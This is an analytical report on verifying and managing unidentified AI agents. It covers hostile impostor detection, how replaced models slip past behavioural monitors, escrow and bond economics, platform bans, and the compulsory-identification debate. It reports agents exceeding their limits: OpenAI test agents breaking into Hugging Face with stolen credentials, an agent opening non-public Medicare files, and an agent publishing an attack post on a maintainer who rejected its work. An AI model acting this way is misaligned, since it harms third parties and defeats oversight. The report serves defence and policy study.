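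When there was no imposter, the warning left the group about 1.5 pawns worse off. Honest agents accused one another, and a few accused themselves. The researchers conclude that agents shouldn't police their own group, but against the strongest imposter, the same warning improved the group's result by more than four pawns. If these medians were averages, warning the group would help overall whenever an imposter was present in more than about a quarter of games. Twenty games per condition is a small sample, and it is odd that warned groups did better with the strongest imposter than with none.

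The outside detector was a much smaller model that read the discussion without joining it, and had trained on earlier imposters but not the strongest ones. Its result is impressive, but the comparison isn't exact, because the same agent was the imposter throughout the games with the detector, while in the other games the role moved from turn to turn. Telling the agents about the detector's suspicions worked less well than silently removing the suspect, and gave a final advantage of only 0.3 pawns.

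The laptop buyer would struggle to copy this method, because the detector needed about 20 labelled examples to adapt to a new kind of imposter, and a buyer rarely has 20 confirmed frauds of the same kind. Le Mercier and colleagues also don't claim that their results extend beyond chess. Another approach looks for signs of an attack in the model's internal activity. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) tests this approach on attacks written in the style of ordinary requests, but only someone with access to that internal activity can use it.

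### Adversaries who wait

The chess imposters had to do harm quickly, but a fraudster in a market can behave honestly for months, leaving no bad conduct to detect until the fraud.

Suppose that out of 1,000 sellers' agents, 950 belong to honest sellers who always deliver and 50, or 5%, belong to fraudsters. Half of the fraudsters cheat on their first order, and the other half deliver ten small orders before stealing from a large one. Of the 975 sellers who complete ten orders successfully, 25 are fraudsters, or about 2.6%. A clean record therefore roughly halves the risk, but further good deliveries don't help the buyer identify the patient fraudsters, who planned to make them. The $10,000 laptop order would still lose money on average, because it breaks even at a fraud risk of about 2%.

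A patient fraudster may build a clean record without spending anything. Selling ten monitors at a normal price can even earn a profit, unlike buying fake ratings. Preparation for an attack can also be hard to spot, even when someone is looking for it. In *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026), an auditing agent noticed a hostile agent's preparatory steps in only 3.0% of cases on medical questions.

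An attacker who hijacks an established agent can exploit its reputation immediately. The wholesaler may have spent five years earning its good record, and the attacker's first dishonest message benefits from that record. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* describes a related trick, in which an operator builds a good reputation with one model and then secretly replaces that model with a malicious one.

### Combining the evidence

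*Who is the 'I' in AI?* proposes to catch that replacement by combining four kinds of evidence, which it calls the ABCD framework:

- The *algorithmic fingerprint* is a record of the agent's software, including a hash of its model's weights. It isn't the kind of fingerprint that a tester infers from answers.
- The *behavioural fingerprint* records how the agent acts over time, for example how quickly it responds and how often it refuses requests.
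- The *cryptographic identity* is an identifier with a key.
- *Delegation* links the agent to a human owner and limits what it may do, and for how long.

The main addition is to compare the agent's behaviour with its recorded software. In the paper's invented example, a trading agent's response time has averaged 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15. The platform raises an alarm if a reading differs from that average by more than three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds, so 280 milliseconds would trigger the alarm and 230 would not.

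The table applies the four checks to three threats against the laptop buyer.

| Check | Sales agent hijacked by an enquiry | Model secretly replaced | Impostor with its own key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Passes | Passes, because the recorded hash doesn't change | Passes if it uses the same model |
| Behavioural | Fails only if a monitored measure changes enough | Fails only if a monitored measure changes enough | No history to compare |
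| Cryptographic | Passes | Passes | Fails if it claims the wholesaler's identifier |
| Delegation | Passes if the action is within the limits | Passes if the action is within the limits | Fails, because it has no grant from the wholesaler |

A replaced model passes the algorithmic check because the operator keeps the weights secret, so outsiders can't recompute their hash and compare it with the record. Remote attestation could help, but the framework leaves out protected hardware so that it works on any machine.

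Of the four checks, behaviour is therefore the only one that might expose a hijacking within the agent's authorised limits. But a hijacked agent that asks buyers for a password probably wouldn't slow down by 45 milliseconds. A buyer that only counted passes would see three out of four and might be reassured, although those three checks would pass whether or not the agent had been hijacked. Monitoring what the agent asks for would work better than monitoring its speed, but someone would have to decide in advance which requests are suspicious.

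The paper proves that its behavioural check detects a replaced model if the replacement moves some monitored measure beyond its limit. The proof depends heavily on that condition. The paper acknowledges that a stealthier replacement would escape detection and that slow networks could cause false alarms. It includes no experiment to show how often either would happen.

Other combined designs leave similar gaps. Zou and colleagues propose an identity card with separate signatures for an agent's developer, code package, operator and place of deployment. With this card, an attacker who takes over the operator's servers couldn't pass the agent off as another developer's. But a hijacked sales agent still has the same developer, code, operator and place of deployment, so its card remains valid.

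Xu and colleagues come closest to addressing hijacking. They recognise that an attacker may make a genuine agent misreport its own condition, so AgentDID checks evidence about the agent's current context and workload as well as its identity. Their experiments measured speed, capacity and cost, but not how well these checks detect hijacking. A test of that would run the checks on a mix of clean and hijacked agents, then count how many hijacked ones they catch and how many clean ones they wrongly refuse.

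## Deciding how to deal with an agent that stays unidentified

The laptop buyer may run every check it can and still not know who controls the seller's agent. It can then refuse the offer, accept it, or propose terms that would reduce its loss from a fraud. The best choice depends on how likely fraud is and how much the buyer could lose. A company can work out much of this before any offer arrives.

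### When a risky deal pays

Let *h* be the chance that an unidentified agent is hostile, *G* the gain from dealing with an honest one, and *L* the loss from dealing with a hostile one. On average, dealing with the agent brings a net gain only if (1 − *h*) × *G* is greater than *h* × *L*, so *h* must be below *G*/(*G* + *L*).

The laptop order saves $200 but risks $10,000, so it is worth placing only if *h* is below about 2%. If 5% of such sellers are fraudsters, the buyer should refuse, because the average result is 0.95 × $200 − 0.05 × $10,000, a loss of $310.

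Suppose the buyer finds a check that 95% of honest sellers and 10% of hostile ones pass, and deals only with sellers that pass. The buyer now gains an average of 0.95 × 0.95 × $200 − 0.05 × 0.10 × $10,000 = $130.50 per offer. Refusing every offer earns nothing, so the check is worth using if it costs less than $130.50 per offer.

The buyer can also reduce the loss without learning anything about the seller. In *escrow*, a third party holds the payment until the goods arrive. Suppose the buyer puts $9,000 into escrow and pays the seller $1,000 directly for freight. A seller who never ships the laptops gets only $1,000, so the buyer's average result is 0.95 × $200 − 0.05 × $1,000, a gain of $140 before the escrow fee.

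If the buyer uses both the check and escrow, the average gain is $175.50, which is only $35.50 more than with escrow alone. A buyer with good escrow therefore has much less reason to pay for identification.

Escrow still requires the buyer to identify the escrow company. This is easier than identifying every seller, but the buyer should be the one to choose the company, because a fraudulent seller could suggest a fake one. The escrow company also needs a way to decide whether laptops that arrive broken count as delivered. Escrow protects only money, not a password or customer list that the buyer's agent has given away.

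### Where the figures mislead

These calculations assume that the buyer knows *h*. The table shows the average result per offer for other values.

| Share of sellers that are hostile | Pay in advance | Check first | Use escrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +$98 | +$178 | +$188 |
| 5% | −$310 | +$130.50 | +$140 |
| 10% | −$820 | +$71 | +$80 |
| 20% | −$1,840 | −$48 | −$40 |

Paying in advance is a good idea if 1% of sellers are hostile and a bad one if 5% are, and a buyer dealing with strangers can rarely tell the two apart. Reid and colleagues think a counterparty's trustworthiness may be unknowable in an open environment, because evidence from its behaviour takes several interactions to gather and is easy for an adversary to manipulate. The buyer therefore does better with terms that are worthwhile across a wide range of possible percentages than with terms that depend on a precise guess.

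The check and escrow columns are similar because each method cuts the expected loss from fraud to a tenth. But the check's 10% failure rate is an estimate, and attackers will try to raise it. If fraudsters learn to pass the check half the time, the buyer loses an average of $69.50 per offer when 5% of sellers are hostile. With escrow, a cleverer fraudster still gets only $1,000 unless they also deceive the escrow company.

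Attackers also choose their targets. Suppose a buyer that uses the check receives 1,000 offers a year, 50 of them hostile, and gains $130,500. Fraudsters then learn that it pays strangers in advance, and they send another 100 offers. The gain falls to $30,500, although neither the check nor the honest sellers have changed. A fraudster who can easily create identities can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of passing, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds.

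The check's failures may not be independent, though, and a company could then lose a large amount all at once. Suppose a company uses the check on 200 offers, 10 of them hostile. It expects about $36,100 in savings and one successful fraud, costing $10,000. If the check fails independently each time, the chance of five or more frauds is only about 0.16%. But if all ten fraudsters use the same trick, there could be a 10% chance that they all succeed and the company loses $100,000. The average loss is the same in both cases, but a small company might not survive losing $100,000 at once.

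Shared software makes such losses more likely. Reid and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which an attacker tampers with a popular tool that many agents use. Within hours, the same malicious instructions are running in agents at dozens of organisations with no business relationship. A company can limit the damage by capping its total unprotected payments to strangers, for instance at $20,000 a month, regardless of how each one does on its checks.

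### Bonds

A *bond* is a deposit that the seller gives to a third party before the deal and forfeits if it cheats. It deters a fraudster who cares only about money if the bond times the chance of detection exceeds the fraudster's gain. If the fraudster could take $10,000 and the third party would detect the fraud 80% of the time, the bond must be more than $12,500. If escrow limits the gain to $1,000, a bond of just over $1,250 is enough.

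Detection here means establishing that the seller cheated, not identifying the seller. The third party already has the money, so nobody has to trace or sue the seller. A bond works well when the laptops never arrive, because the buyer will certainly notice, but it works badly for harm that is hard to notice, such as the copying of confidential data, because the bond would have to be enormous.

The bond also has to cover all the seller's open orders. Otherwise, a fraudster could post one bond of $12,500, cheat ten buyers at the same time, and take $100,000 while forfeiting only the bond.

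Honest sellers get a bond back, unlike an entry fee, but they can't use the money in the meantime. Borrowing $12,500 for 30 days at 8% a year costs about $82, which is a lot on a sale where the buyer saves $200. Also, if the buyer receives the whole bond whenever it complains, a dishonest buyer can profit by claiming that laptops it received never came. Limiting the buyer's share to its actual loss would reduce this temptation, but the third party would still need evidence of delivery.

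### Two ways to deploy an agent among strangers

Financial terms don't protect a company whose agent follows a stranger's instructions or reveals its secrets. Reid and colleagues note that a company can keep its agents out of open environments. For companies that do use agents there, they describe two nearly opposite designs.

One option is for the company to restrict its own agent tightly, giving it few tools, a narrow goal and set procedures, so that it can't do much harm even if a counterparty deceives it. Reid and colleagues' examples include Buddy, an assistant from the Australian hardware chain Bunnings. Buddy represents agents that give standard answers or help customers choose from a catalogue. These restrictions make the agent much less useful.

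A restricted version of the laptop buyer's agent might only collect quotes, on a form with fields for the product, price and delivery date. Suppose a hijacked sales agent asks it for the office network password. The form has no field for passwords and the buyer's agent doesn't know the password, so this request fails even if the buyer hasn't detected the hijacking.

The other design is a general-purpose agent that relies on voluntary shared infrastructure, such as identity registries and reputation systems. The agent must be able to connect to this infrastructure, find other agents that use the same standards, and verify that they do. Reid and colleagues call this *polycentric governance*, because several independent authorities operate in the same domain. They consider today's infrastructure largely immature, and warn that the agents it is supposed to verify could attack or capture it.

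They advise companies with such agents to refuse interactions outside the infrastructure they rely on, and to treat counterparties inside it as untrusted too. A company following this advice would therefore refuse an unidentified seller that hasn't joined. A company that wants to hear from such sellers needs the restricted design, at least for the agent that talks to them.

Both designs call for testing by people who try to defeat them. Some testers play a hostile counterparty, which gives the company an idea of how often an attack succeeds. Others take the place of the agent's own model and try to break out of its restrictions. This second test is particularly useful when *h* is unknown, because it shows how large *L* could be if the attacker had complete control.

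### Limits for the buyer's agent

Reid and colleagues recommend an explicit *engagement policy* that sets out which counterparties an agent may deal with, at what stakes, after what verification, and when it must withdraw. The laptop buyer's policy might look like this, with invented limits:

| Situation | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Unidentified seller | Request a quote on the standard form |
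| Unidentified seller that accepts escrow | Prepare an order with up to $1,000 at risk, for a person to approve |
| Verified company whose grant covers the sale | Order up to $2,000 alone, and ask a person above that |
| Any seller that asks for a password or changes its bank account | Stop and alert a person |

The buyer could add a rule that no more than $5,000 may be at risk with unidentified sellers at any time.

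Limiting the size of orders doesn't make a bad deal profitable. If a $100 order saves $2, the buyer still needs a fraud rate below about 2% to break even or better, and at 5% it loses $3.10 on average. But the buyer can afford that loss, and small orders attract fewer fraudsters and provide some evidence of how often strangers deliver. That evidence is a poor guide to larger orders, since a patient fraudster will deliver the small ones.

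The buyer should also start a separate context for each counterparty, containing only what that deal requires. The agent then can't reveal one seller's prices to another, and instructions hidden in one seller's message don't affect the next negotiation, provided the agent doesn't copy them into a shared memory. But separation can also hide earlier warning signs from the agent. The impostor in *Agents of Chaos* succeeded in a new channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier attempts. Ordinary software could check a list of suspicious accounts and past warnings before each conversation, which would preserve that information without carrying over the sellers' messages.

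Human approval helps most when the person can learn something that the agent can't, for example by calling the wholesaler. Someone who reads only the agent's summary of a fraudulent offer may well approve it. The approval screen should at least show the actual amount and bank account. A proper review that costs $30 in staff time is sensible for an order that saves $200 but not for one that saves $2.

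Hard caps limit the damage when other safeguards fail. Reid and colleagues suggest limits on how fast an agent acts, how often it uses each tool and how much it consumes in total, and compare these to the circuit breakers that halt trading in financial markets. In Microsoft's relay test, such limits stopped the malicious message only after agents had sent private data. Choosing the thresholds is difficult because a cap low enough to stop an attack early may also interrupt legitimate work on a busy day.

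### Companies that refuse agents

Websites face a similar decision when a stranger's agent tries to shop or use an account. On 11 November 2026, United Airlines announced a ban on unauthorised third-party agents, both on its own site and through travel agencies. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* quotes a statement in which United warned that customers who share a login with an assistant may reveal private data, and that the assistant might cause "unintended purchases, account changes, or use of MileagePlus miles". United also said that check-in requires a human to confirm that their bags contain nothing prohibited.

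United presented these harms as possibilities, but Biometric Update's *Indicio*, which covers a webinar by a company that sells digital credentials, reports that United acted after seeing them. Such mistakes do happen, though. According to the same article, Meta employees testing the company's Muse agent complained that it had booked a non-refundable Airbnb without permission. Meta called the problems they raised "isolated incidents".

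Search Engine Journal's *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open* explains that United bans agents that lack its written permission, even if a person supervises them, and that it doesn't yet work with any third-party agent. United would therefore turn away even an agent that could prove its operator, its principal and its authority. The airline exempts search engines that index its public pages, and assistive technology that a person uses.

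Security is probably not the only motive. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said he didn't want to "create another middleman". The aviation analyst Henry Harteveldt told CBS News that flight searches cost airlines money, and that United undoubtedly wants to avoid paying for a surge of bot searches.

United has also reserved the right to cancel without notice any reservation that an agent manages, according to Colhoun's *United Airlines Blocks Unauthorized Third-Party AI Bookings*. It won't cancel a booking made before 11 November on the grounds that an agent made it. The threat of cancellation works a little like a bond, because the customer has something to lose even if United never discovers who runs the agent.

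Amazon began blocking Meta's AI agent, Muse, on 20 September, after Meta declined to stop the agent from accessing Amazon's shop. An Amazon spokesperson, quoted in The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026), said that such applications "should operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". Amazon is demanding that agents identify themselves and also claiming the right to refuse those that do.

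SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace* reports that Amazon requires agents to declare themselves in their web requests and that Muse did not. Amazon objected to an "undisclosed third party moving through customer accounts", according to the same article. Meta maintains that Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them, according to Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*. That would reduce the risk of a stolen password, but Muse could still make an unwanted purchase.

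Amazon also has its own shopping agents, so it may benefit commercially from blocking rival ones. A draft bill from the Office of Senator Warner (2026) would let the US Federal Trade Commission require large platforms in this position to give other companies' agents equivalent access.

The evidence about banks is less direct. Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* lists JPMorgan Chase among the businesses that block agents. United said in a release, quoted in Scripps News' *United Airlines blocks AI assistants from booking flights*, that leaders in banking and retail "have taken similar actions". Bank of America has advised customers not to share their banking passwords with third-party AI tools, according to Jolyen's *United Airlines Blocks AI Agents From Booking Flights Over Security Risks*, but this advice is not a technical block.

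### Access through the customer's account

Delta Air Lines lets agents book through a customer's authenticated account and holds the customer responsible for supervising them, according to Biometric Update. Its chief executive, Ed Bastian, explained why in a Bloomberg interview after United's announcement: "We understand who Lisa is, not who Lisa's agent is." Shaikh, in *Ed Bastian Says Delta Will Take ‘Nuanced’ Approach to AI Agents*, also quotes him as saying that Delta can recognise agents when they arrive and will let Lisa do only what it knows she wants, such as checking in. United gives check-in as its example of something an agent should not do, but Bastian didn't say whether Lisa's agent could complete it without her.

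A login doesn't show that the account holder wants what an agent does with it. The Indicio webinar used the hypothetical case of Sarah, who gives her household's assistant her frequent-flyer login so that it can watch fares. One night the assistant spends 120,000 of her miles. Her husband may have asked it about a flight, or an attacker may have hijacked her account, and the airline can't tell which.

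In the decision rule, Delta's policy reduces the airline's *L* by moving some of the loss to customers. That gives customers a reason to choose and supervise their agents carefully. The policy doesn't reduce the total loss unless they do, and a customer like Sarah may not find out until the miles are gone.

Other companies admit particular agents through partnerships. CNA's *United Airlines moves to block AI agents from its platform over security concerns* reports that Walmart has partnered with Meta on Muse, while Expedia and Booking work with OpenAI. Southwest lets ChatGPT users view its flights. A partner knows which company runs the agent and can complain to that company when something goes wrong, but an airline can't do this with an unknown agent.

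### What refusing honest agents costs

When the laptop buyer refuses all 1,000 offers, it avoids $500,000 in fraud but gives up $190,000 in savings from the 950 honest sellers. A website that blocks agents loses less than one would expect from this comparison, because some of its customers will come back and place the order themselves.

Suppose a shop receives 1,000 orders from agents. It earns $10 on each of the 950 that customers wanted, and loses $100 on each of the 50 that they didn't. If it allows agents, it makes $4,500 ($9,500 − $5,000). If it blocks them and half of the 950 customers return to order for themselves, it makes $4,750, so blocking is slightly better. If only a quarter return, it makes about $2,400, so allowing agents is better.

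For now, few orders are at stake. Engadget reports that Uber handled 320 million trips and deliveries in the week of Halloween, of which agents ordered 500 meals and four rides. That is fewer than two per million, although the figure may omit agents that Uber didn't recognise. Bastian also described Delta's volumes as modest, but Asianet Newsable's *DAL Stock Heads For Red Week* reports that he sees them rising quickly. At the Indicio webinar, a speaker cited research in which 40% of travellers said they would use AI when booking, but this measures interest, not purchases.

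If more people let agents buy for them, fewer customers whose agents are blocked may return to order themselves, because the agent can buy from a competitor instead. The Business Times says Amazon is unlikely to lose much business from its ban in the short term, but could later lose sales and advertising revenue if agents start choosing other shops.

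## Tracing agents after harm and the dispute over compulsory identification

Escrow and spending caps limit how much a stranger's agent can take, but some agents will still do harm, and someone then has to find out who ran them. Three cases from 2026 show different obstacles to doing so. The AI company Hugging Face knew that agents had broken into its systems but not who ran them. The Australian government didn't know that an agent had broken in. A volunteer programmer could read everything an agent published about him but couldn't find its owner.

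### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into part of its systems. OpenAI was running the agents in a cyber-security test and had meant to keep them off the internet. The table combines Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) with a later technical report by OpenAI.

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
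|---|---|---|
| 13–15 July | Discovers the break-in | Has noticed nothing |
| 16 July | Announces the attack and says it has told the police, without knowing who is responsible | Has not yet connected the attack with its own tests |
| 17 July | Hears from OpenAI, one of its customers | Asks whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Still doesn't know who is responsible | Gets an alert about strange behaviour in a test, but sees no link to Hugging Face |
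| 20 July | Learns that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible | Works this out by comparing evidence with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | Discusses the incident publicly | Announces that its models were behind the attack |

Most identification methods would have done little to shorten the search. An operator signs the traffic it means to send, and OpenAI hadn't meant these agents to reach Hugging Face. Checking who owned the accounts would have misled investigators, because the agents used the login credentials of people who had done nothing worse than leave them exposed.

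Identifying the model would have been difficult too. Hugging Face thought it might be a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed, or an openly available one without any. An unreleased OpenAI research model did most of the work, and a fingerprinting tool can't recognise a model it has no examples of. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Recognising Sol might have pointed to OpenAI as the developer, but it wouldn't have shown that OpenAI was also the operator.

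The search ended when the two companies compared evidence. On 20 July, OpenAI's security staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response, and had also found an OpenAI server name and the same outside account.

The companies were in contact on 17 July, so an earlier comparison might have saved up to three days. OpenAI doesn't say whether Hugging Face had found the server name by then. It would help if victims had a standard way to send AI companies a list of stolen credentials and suspicious addresses to check against their logs, though this would work only if the companies keep good logs and answer honestly.

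OpenAI also had chances to stop the agents before the attack. On 27 June, its staff traced unusual network activity to a test of the same kind and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, they shut down an internal service after finding that agents had taken it over, but the tests resumed two days later. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals. Better identification wouldn't have helped at this stage, because OpenAI already knew whose agents they were.

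An identity check could also have helped Hugging Face investigate the attack. When its investigators asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack, the models' safety filters blocked them because the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The investigators instead ran an openly available model on Hugging Face's own machines and worked through more than 17,000 logged events in hours. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to its models without the restrictive filters.

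### The Medicare portal

In June, an OpenAI research agent studying medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agency Services Australia runs the portal. The table is based on Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which uses emails and text messages that a minister later released to parliament. Dates are Australian.

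| Date | OpenAI | Australian government |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Its agent opens the files | Notices nothing |
| By 12 August | Has found and recorded the incident in a review of old runs | Still unaware |
| 10 September | Emails an inbox for security tips from the public | Doesn't see the email |
| 11 September | Waits for a reply | Finds the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | Still waiting | Confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline |
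| 16 September | Hears from Australia's digital intelligence agency | Asks OpenAI for more detail |
| 19 September | Talks with Services Australia several times | Tells the prime minister's office |

The 84 days in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* run from 18 June, US time, when the agent first accessed the portal. OpenAI knew about the incident for at least the last 29 of those days, but may not have known before then. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He now thinks it is better to warn victims with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

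Kwon also agreed that the breach might have stayed undiscovered without OpenAI's email. A signature on the agent's requests would have put OpenAI's name in the portal's logs on the first day, but nobody had a reason to search those logs. The signature would have been useful later, when Services Australia was reviewing the logs to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI reported. A credential naming the agent's principal would have added nothing, because OpenAI was both operator and principal.

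A reporting deadline would have saved more time. If OpenAI had been required to tell victims within 72 hours of recording an incident, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier. But a deadline that starts when the operator discovers an incident gives operators a reason not to look, because a less careful company could save the money a search requires and have nothing to report. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day to search its records for similar cases, and it has notified over 100 organisations worldwide.

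The warning also raised an identity problem. Australia's minister for the public service, Katy Gallagher, said that the inbox was prone to hoaxes and that staff checked it only once a day. An email from a stranger claiming to be from OpenAI and to have found a security flaw in a government website looks much like a hoax. Arranging a contact in advance would have helped, and so would also sending the warning to the intelligence agency.

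Nobody faced charges even after the government knew whose agent it was. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

### The matplotlib agent

In February 2026, an agent offered a small improvement to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project requires contributions to come from people. The agent looked through his earlier work and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and hypocrisy.

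Willison (2026) concluded on 12 February, from the agent's profile and behaviour, that it was running on OpenClaw. That didn't identify its owner, because no company keeps a list of OpenClaw's users. When Shambaugh wrote about the case again, the agent was still active on GitHub and nobody had claimed it, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*. The AI Incident Database lists a later post by Shambaugh titled "The Operator Came Forward", so the search seems to have ended because the owner chose to come forward.

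A signature would have been little use here, because the agent's GitHub account already showed that the same agent was behind several messages. Recognising the underlying model wouldn't have narrowed the search much either. If GitHub had required a verified owner for each agent's account, it could have contacted the owner on the first day, whether or not it told Shambaugh the name. Of the three cases, this is the one where compulsory identification would most clearly have shortened the search.

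Knowing the owner's name still wouldn't have explained the attack. The owner might have ordered the post, written general instructions that encouraged it, or known nothing about it. To find out, Shambaugh would have needed the agent's instructions and logs, which only the owner was likely to have.

### Legal duties by the end of 2026

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, whose transparency duties began to apply in August 2026, requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious. The laptop wholesaler's agent therefore can't pass itself off as a human salesperson, but it doesn't have to say whose agent it is. Because the rule protects people, it also seems to offer nothing to a buyer's agent that negotiates with the wholesaler's agent without human involvement.

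Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the rules in the EU, the United States, China, Japan and Singapore in April 2026. They listed no general duty for an agent to name its operator to everyone it deals with. They also found that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents. The AI Act, for example, classifies systems by risk but doesn't assign responsibility when an agent exceeds the authority its principal gave it.

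China's labelling rules are perhaps the closest to a naming duty. Since September 2025, they have required AI services to put the provider's name or code in the metadata of files they generate. The metadata can identify the company whose service made an image, but not the customer whose agent sent it. Otsuka and colleagues note that complying with the EU's disclosure rules doesn't guarantee compliance with China's, so an agent that works across borders may have to satisfy each separately.

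Older EU rules on electronic commerce also require online businesses to give their name and address, even when an agent handles their sales. This helps a buyer dealing with an honest wholesaler, but a fraudster will give a false name, so the buyer wants evidence of the seller's identity as well as a statement.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on agent identity. One of its centres published a concept paper with five focus areas, which Otsuka and colleagues consider sound in direction but too general to implement. Another centre started an initiative on standards for agents in February 2026. Standards aren't laws, however, and the US had no federal law on AI identity when Otsuka and colleagues wrote. The EU's digital identity wallet, which member states must offer, is more concrete, but its designers intended it for citizens rather than agents.

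Australia moved towards compulsory reporting after the Medicare incident. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that the government will require companies to disclose immediately when their models "go rogue". Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes weaker wording from the recommendation itself, that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting".

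The length of the reporting period was still unclear in November, and Information Age expects dedicated legislation in 2027. HeadTopics says companies that report promptly are likely to get some protection from penalties, which would reduce the incentive to avoid looking for problems. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. These plans would require the operator to tell the authorities after something goes wrong, but wouldn't require an agent to identify who it belongs to when it arrives.

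### Amazon against Perplexity

In the best-known lawsuit over an undeclared agent, Amazon sued Perplexity over its Comet browser in a federal court in California in November 2025, relying on laws against unauthorised access to computers. Amazon alleged that Comet disguised its automated shopping as ordinary browsing in Chrome. Perplexity argues that Comet acts for the customer, with the customer's permission, and so doesn't need separate permission from the shop.

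In March 2026, the judge provisionally sided with Amazon. She accepted that customers had let Comet into their accounts, but thought Amazon was likely to show that Comet also needed Amazon's authorisation. An appeals court soon put her order on hold, and neither decision was a final ruling.

The case combines the question of whether an agent must declare itself with the question of whether a site may turn it away once it has, but a legislator could answer them separately. Perplexity has less reason to declare Comet if Amazon can then block it. A law that required declaration but limited refusals might serve customers better than a victory for either company.

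An Amazon victory would also do little to reveal who controls an agent, since an agent's declaration would identify only the software using a customer's account. The laws in the case concern access to computers, so a ruling might not affect a sales agent that merely sends an offer to a public address.

### Deterrence, redress and recall

Supporters of compulsory identification argue that a voluntary system misses the agents that people most need to trace. Banks require customers to identify themselves for a similar reason, since money launderers could decline if identification were optional.

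Making operators traceable could deter carelessness as well as fraud. Suppose an operator has a 50% chance each year of causing $100,000 of harm to strangers, and could prevent it by spending $20,000 a year on monitoring. If victims can trace the operator 10% of the time and it then pays in full, monitoring saves it only $5,000 a year on average, so it won't buy it. Monitoring pays for itself once the chance of being traced exceeds 40%. It benefits society in either case, since $20,000 prevents an average of $50,000 in harm.

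Opponents can answer that the worst incidents of 2026 involved companies that were easy to find. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though OpenAI has offices, lawyers and a reputation. This is a fair objection to the claim that identification is enough, but it doesn't show that traceability has no effect, because nobody knows how careful OpenAI would have been if it had expected to stay anonymous.

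Victims also need more than a name to get redress. The buyer whose laptops never arrive has a simple claim against the wholesaler. It is less clear who should pay when an agent exceeds its instructions, or when three companies each supplied part of it. Supporters of compulsory identification reply that courts can't settle these questions if the victim has nobody to sue, so identification has to come first, even if it is incomplete.

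The practical argument for compulsory identification is that it would help with recalls. Suppose the makers of an agent framework discover a flaw that makes it leak passwords, and 10,000 people are running it at home. The makers can publish a warning, but they can't contact users they don't know about. With a register of owners, they or a regulator could write to all 10,000.

Opponents reasonably reply that recall requires a working contact address, not a legal name. An agent could carry an address for urgent complaints without revealing who owns it. Such an address would have let Shambaugh reach the matplotlib agent's owner, and it would have let the people AISI's agents contacted in July alert AISI. It would not help against a fraudster, who would ignore the complaints.

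The most common objection to compulsory identification is that criminals won't comply. Supporters don't need them to, because if sites refuse unidentified agents, criminals have to steal or rent an identity, which costs money and sometimes leaves a trail. But the Hugging Face agents used stolen credentials without any criminal directing them, and the trail led to innocent people. Compulsory identification could make investigators too confident that the person whose identity an agent uses is the one who controls it.

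### Tracking, dissidents and whistleblowers

People will probably ask agents about matters they would hesitate to raise with a colleague. An agent might look up a disease, ask a lawyer about divorce and compare trade unions, all for the same owner. If it gives every site the same name or number, the site operators can put together a detailed picture of that owner. Each operator would learn much less from a person browsing without an account.

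A law could reduce this problem by letting the agent use a different code at each site, or an anonymous token where the site only needs to know that a human is involved. The codes would prevent sites from matching their records of the same agent, but the operator would still see all the visits, and a government could order it to hand over its records.

South Korea's experience with compulsory identification of people online is a warning for similar rules on agents. From 2007, it required users of large websites to verify their identity before posting. In 2011, hackers stole the data of about 35 million users from one internet company. The Constitutional Court struck down the requirement in 2012, finding that its public benefits didn't justify the restriction on speech. Supporters of compulsory identification can point out that newer credentials let a site check a fact about someone without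 storing an identity number, so one break-in would expose less. But the company that first verifies an agent's owner may still have to keep records, and it would be an attractive target for hackers.

Compulsory identification is riskier for whistleblowers and dissidents. Suppose a nurse asks an agent to send a newspaper evidence that her hospital is hiding deaths. If the agent has to identify her to every server it contacts, the hospital may be able to find her name in the logs. A government that runs the credential issuer might also be able to identify a dissident.

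Supporters usually respond by proposing exemptions. A law could require identification for payments, contracts and new accounts but exempt speech. That would protect the nurse and still cover the laptop order. But the matplotlib agent harmed Shambaugh with a blog post, so the exemption would also have protected its owner. Lawmakers can't fully protect anonymous speech by agents and also guarantee that the target of an agent's speech can find the agent's owner.

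Chan and colleagues recommend keeping services open to AI systems without IDs. This would protect people who can't safely identify themselves, but only if the services they need follow the recommendation. If banks, airlines and shops all refuse unidentified agents, people could still legally use one, but it would not do much for them.

### Self-hosted agents and the firms that vouch

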